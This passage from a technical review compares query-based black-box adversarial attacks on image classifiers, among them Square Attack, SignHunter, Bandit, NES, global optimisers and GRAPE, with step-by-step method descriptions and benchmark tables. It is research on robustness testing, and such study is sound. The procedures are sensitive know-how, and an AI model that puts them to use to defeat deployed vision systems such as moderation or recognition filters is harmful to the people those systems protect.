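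The argument also covers some curved objectives. If f is straight or bends upward as each pixel varies alone, it has a maximum at one end of that pixel's interval. The attacker can then move each pixel in turn to its better end without lowering f. The argument fails where f bends downward or peaks at a kink, as −|x_i − 0.5| does at x_i = 0.5. Neural networks can have such peaks, but an attack only needs some corner where f is positive.

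In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran a full-access gradient attack to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 grey levels, and found most pixels at one end of the budget or the other. On 100 images, a simple search restricted to these two extremes reached about the same objective value as the gradient attack, and a more thorough search reached slightly higher values.

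Under a Euclidean budget, one pixel can move further if others move less, so the sizes of the slopes matter again. An attacker who uses only signs has to move every pixel by the same amount, ε/√d. For a linear f with normally distributed slopes and no pixel limits, this gives 80% of the best possible gain, but the shortfall can be much larger on a real network. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) attacked an MNIST network trained to withstand per-pixel changes, using a Euclidean budget of 2.5. The Euclidean version of SignHunter, which makes only equal moves, left 94.9% of the images correctly classified, compared with 32.4% for Bandit and 2.4% for the Square Attack. With this budget, equal moves change each pixel by only 0.09, while the usual per-pixel test for this network allows 0.3.

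### Three searches among the corners

The Square Attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each stripe and colour channel. In each iteration, the attacker picks a square at a random position, adds either +2ε or −2ε to all its pixels in each channel, and clips the result to the feasible set. A change of 2ε can move any pixel from one end of its interval to the other, so after clipping, the square's pixels in each channel are all at the same end of their intervals. The attacker sends the new image to the model and keeps it only if f has risen. For a 224 × 224 photograph and 10,000 queries, the side of the square shrinks on a fixed schedule from 50 pixels to 3.

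Moon and colleagues start with every pixel at its lower limit and divide each colour channel into square blocks. The attacker uses one query per block to measure how much f increases when that block switches to its upper limit. The attacker then takes the block with the largest recorded gain and measures it again, because earlier switches may have changed it. If the new gain is positive and larger than the next block's recorded gain, the attacker switches the block. If another block now has a larger recorded gain, the measured block returns to the queue with its new gain. Once no block offers a positive gain, the attacker uses the same procedure to switch blocks back, then splits each block into four and continues. With blocks 32 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 147 blocks, so the first pass takes at least 147 queries.

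The queue saves queries if a block's gain can only shrink as other blocks switch, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel classifier for which submodularity fails. Switching the second pixel gains 0.57 when the first is low and 1.43 when it is high. The failure comes from their objective, the negative log-probability of the correct class. If the objective is instead the difference of log-probabilities, it is linear for the same classifier, and the gain is 2 in both cases. They also prove that the search reaches at least a third of the best value if the objective is submodular and never negative. They add a constant to keep the objective from being negative, so an attacker cannot tell from the guarantee whether f will turn positive.

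SignHunter, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's method, begins with a random list of signs. The attacker flips all of them, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, and undoes any flip that lowers f below its best value so far. If all slopes are equally steep and the starting list is right in the first half and wrong in the second, the attacker finds every sign in three flips. For a nearly linear f, a full pass is at least as effective as one full-access sign step. A full pass takes up to 2,048 queries for an MNIST digit and about a million for Inception-v3, but most attacks succeed long before the pass ends.

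The pixel limits cause little trouble in any of these searches. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) states the linear problem that Moon and colleagues solve with a limit only on the change from the original image. Clipping x_i ± ε to [0,1] adds the pixel limits and always gives an end of the pixel's allowed interval. Each query is also a candidate for the final image, so no formula depends on a displacement that clipping has changed.

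Flipping a white pixel moves it by ε instead of 2ε, so its slope correctly counts half as much when the attacker compares two corners. The same halving biases a gradient estimate. If the budget is a whole number of grey levels, the attacker can also save every corner of an 8-bit image without rounding.

### Where the advantage comes from

Searching corners does not in itself extract more information from a query. Suppose f is linear, the slopes of different pixels are unrelated and normally distributed, and few pixels are saturated. By the time SignHunter has tested K separate blocks, it has used about 2K queries and chosen the better of two sign patterns in each block. The resulting image achieves on average a share

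√(K/d)

of the best corner's gain. NES with K pairs of probes also uses 2K queries, and its estimate has a cosine of about √(K/d) with the gradient. A sign step of the full budget along that estimate achieves the same share.

A practical advantage must therefore come from patterns in the slopes or from how f behaves over long moves. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested variants of their attack on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 0.05. Every variant in the table succeeded on all the images it attacked.

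| Pixels changed together | Signs | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independent | 401 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour channel | 339 |
| Square | Independent | 153 |
| Square | One per colour channel | 73 |

For a linear f with unrelated slopes, the four variants would do equally well. They attribute the large effect of squares to the first layer of a convolutional network, which applies small square filters across the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions, so it can change the filters' outputs the most. Rectangles needed 93 queries on average. The striped start matters less, since a random start raised the average for squares from 73 to 91.

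Even the weakest variant, which used scattered pixels and independent signs, needed fewer queries than Bandit's average of 727 on the same network. This suggests that long moves between corners have a benefit that the linear calculation leaves out, although Bandit might have done better with other settings.

### Corner searches against gradient estimators

Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared complete attacks on three ImageNet networks, with the same budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The averages include only successful attacks. These results date from 2019 and 2020 and are mainly of historical interest.

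| Attack | Failures, Inception-v3 | Failures, ResNet-50 | Failures, VGG-16 | Queries, Inception-v3 | Queries, ResNet-50 | Queries, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (gradient estimate) | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 957 | 727 | 394 |
| Moon and colleagues | 1.5% | – | – | 722 | – | – |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Square | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 197 | 73 | 31 |

Square needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the random stripes it starts with were enough for at least half of its successful attacks. Undefended networks are so fragile at this budget that the comparison partly measures how well the starting pattern works.

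Bandit needed 5 to 13 times as many queries as Square. With a Euclidean budget of 5, it needed only 1.4 to 1.5 times as many, as one would expect if much of Square's advantage comes from searching corners. (Square also solved more of the difficult images, which raises its average query count.) The Euclidean version of Square does not search corners. It picks two windows, removes the change in one and uses the freed budget in the other. It also adds back any length that clipping to the pixel limits removed in earlier iterations.

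The table does not include NES, but NES succeeded as often as Square in the earlier tests by Qin and colleagues on an undefended ResNet-50 and by Ruiz and colleagues on facial expressions. In the facial-expression test, NES needed only about 13% more queries. The gap between Square and a plain gradient estimator can therefore be small.

In 2026, Javeri and colleagues tested attacks on undefended networks with a budget of 0.05 and only 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, Square, Bandit and SignHunter each succeeded on at least 98% of images, and their successful attacks took an average of 112, 186 and 230 queries respectively. A search over signs, as in SignHunter, can therefore need more queries than a gradient estimate, as in Bandit. Square's lead over Bandit was larger on ImageNet. Against ResNet-50, Square succeeded on 99.5% of images with an average of 134 queries, and Bandit on 87.1% with 252.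 Against the transformer ViT-B/16, Square succeeded on 97.9% and Bandit on 76.5%. A transformer has no small filters sliding over the image, so the filter argument cannot explain all of Square's lead, although ViT-B/16 begins by cutting the image into square patches.

Direct search has a clearer advantage when a defence makes the gradients misleading, as the training method Clean Logit Pairing does. On an MNIST network trained with it, a single run of a full-access gradient attack left 62.4% of images correctly classified at a budget of 0.3. Bandit left 33.3% and Square 6.1%. But SignHunter left 62.1%, so staying at the corners was not enough to make an attack effective. The full-access attack did slightly better than Square, at 4.1%, but only with 10,000 restarts.

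Gradient estimation still outperforms Square in some tests. *GSBA^K* (2025) describes an attack that estimates gradients at the decision boundary and succeeds if the perturbation is smaller than a set distance, evidently Euclidean. In the untargeted test, the success rates after 1,000 queries were 28.2% for this attack and 27.3% for Square. After 20,000 queries, they were 83.4% and 61.8%. In the targeted test, they were 67.9% and 25.7% after 40,000 queries. Square quickly finds some adversarial image, but finding a small perturbation in Euclidean distance depends more on the sizes of the slopes, which Square never measures.

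### When the objective has a target value

In the portrait experiment by Yeh and colleagues, Square did much worse than RGF on the networks for hair colour and glasses, probably because of the attack's objective. An attack on a classifier succeeds once f crosses zero, so a larger push in the right direction usually does no harm. But Yeh and colleagues wanted the network's output to match the original photograph, which gives every output pixel a target value that the attack can overshoot.

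If a network adds 0.03 to a pixel whatever its value, the best perturbation is −0.03, which cancels the change exactly. With a budget of 0.1, the better of the two limits is −0.1, which leaves a squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0009 for no perturbation. In parts of the portrait that the network does not alter, the best perturbation may be close to zero, but Square moves every pixel to an end of its interval. RGF can make small changes that leave a pixel inside its interval.

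The results of Ruiz and colleagues fit this explanation. In their experiments, Square succeeded almost every time when there was no per-pixel budget, although the networks and the thresholds for success also differed. No published experiment on the portrait task appears to use a version of Square that can also choose values inside the intervals.

### Global optimisers

Random search is the simplest of many methods that use only function values. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven others with their default settings. These included a genetic algorithm and four versions of differential evolution, which forms new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Each method kept a population of 500 perturbations for up to 500 iterations, or 250,000 queries. The objective was the negative log-probability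 of the correct class minus a penalty of α times the squared size of the perturbation.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, the genetic algorithm with α = 1 had the highest success rate, 82%. With a budget of 0.2, it reached 97% with α = 0.1. On ImageNet, the highest rate was 90% at a budget of 0.1, and several methods reached 100% at 0.2. At 0.01, no attacks succeeded on ImageNet and very few did on CIFAR-10. The success rates are multiples of 1/77 for CIFAR-10 and 1/20 for ImageNet, so the tests probably used only 77 and 20 images.

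Zarzecki and Arabas did not test Square or a gradient estimator on these networks. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Javeri and colleagues, Square succeeded on nearly every image with half the smaller of these two budgets and at most 1,000 queries. A fair test would use the same network, but the large gap suggests that untuned global optimisers are poor attacks.

In their experiments without a size penalty, basic differential evolution moved furthest towards the corners and reached the highest objective. At a budget of 0.1, its successful perturbations had a root-mean-square size of 0.071 per pixel, compared with 0.1 for a full corner and 0.058 for uniform random noise. The genetic algorithm stayed at 0.057, about the same as random noise.

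Without a size penalty, nearly all the successes came at the first count recorded for time to success. The paper labels these counts as queries, but values this low make more sense as iterations. If so, the first random population produced these successes and further optimisation added almost none. Success rates were higher with the penalty, although it should not make misclassification easier, so the runs without it may have stopped too early.

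Zarzecki and Arabas argue that attacks need global optimisers because the problem has many local optima. As evidence, they report that a random local search ended at different perturbations when run with different seeds. But this search adds random pixel changes until the label flips and then trims them, so it would end at different perturbations even for a linear classifier, whose decision boundary can be crossed at countless points.

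### Bayesian optimisation

Zhao and colleagues tried Bayesian optimisation in place of RGF. Its statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts f at every image and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses such a model to infer the gradient, so the attacker still estimates a gradient, but in a different way. The attacker begins each round with five queries, placed where they most reduce the uncertainty about the gradient. The attacker then takes up to 30 steps and updates the model with the score after each one.

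At each step, GRAPE picks the direction with the largest expected gain, assuming that the direction raises f. An earlier method, MPD, picks the direction most likely to raise f. Suppose one direction has an estimated slope of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a slope of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have a 97.7% chance of raising f, but their expected gains when they do are about 2.1 and 0.21, so GRAPE prefers the first. GRAPE can also favour a riskier direction. It would choose a direction with an estimated slope of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 over both of these, because the expected gain when f rises is about 2.4, even though the direction lowers f half the time.

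Suwandi and Yin report the average number of queries to a successful attack over ten runs.

| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |
| NEST-BO, which also models curvature | 719 | 1,123 |
| MPD | 827 | 1,338 |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 1,589 | 2,563 |
| Random search | 1,971 | 3,222 |

GRAPE clearly beats the other Bayesian methods, but Suwandi and Yin did not compare it with NES, Square or SignHunter. The CIFAR-10 budget is four times the common 0.05, and both budgets are large enough for plain random search to succeed. Suwandi and Yin also give the CIFAR-10 problem 1,024 dimensions, although a colour image has 3,072 pixel values. In tests by Javeri and colleagues, Square needed an average of 112 queries on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report an average of 12 for SignHunter on a standard MNIST network. The networks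 differ, so these figures do not establish how the methods rank. The success curves for GRAPE cover 50 images per dataset and stop at 2,000 queries.

The theory behind GRAPE assumes that the image never reaches the edge of the feasible set. In the experiments, each step is a tenth of the set's diameter. If a step spreads evenly over the pixels, it moves each by a fifth of its budget, so five steps in the same direction reach the limit, and a round can have up to 30 steps. Suwandi and Yin project the image back after every step, which their theorem does not cover. The theorem shows that the chosen direction approaches the steepest one in Euclidean distance as the uncertainty about the gradient vanishes. If f is nearly linear and the budget is per pixel, an attacker who knows the gradient that well would do better to go straight to the corner given by the gradient's signs.
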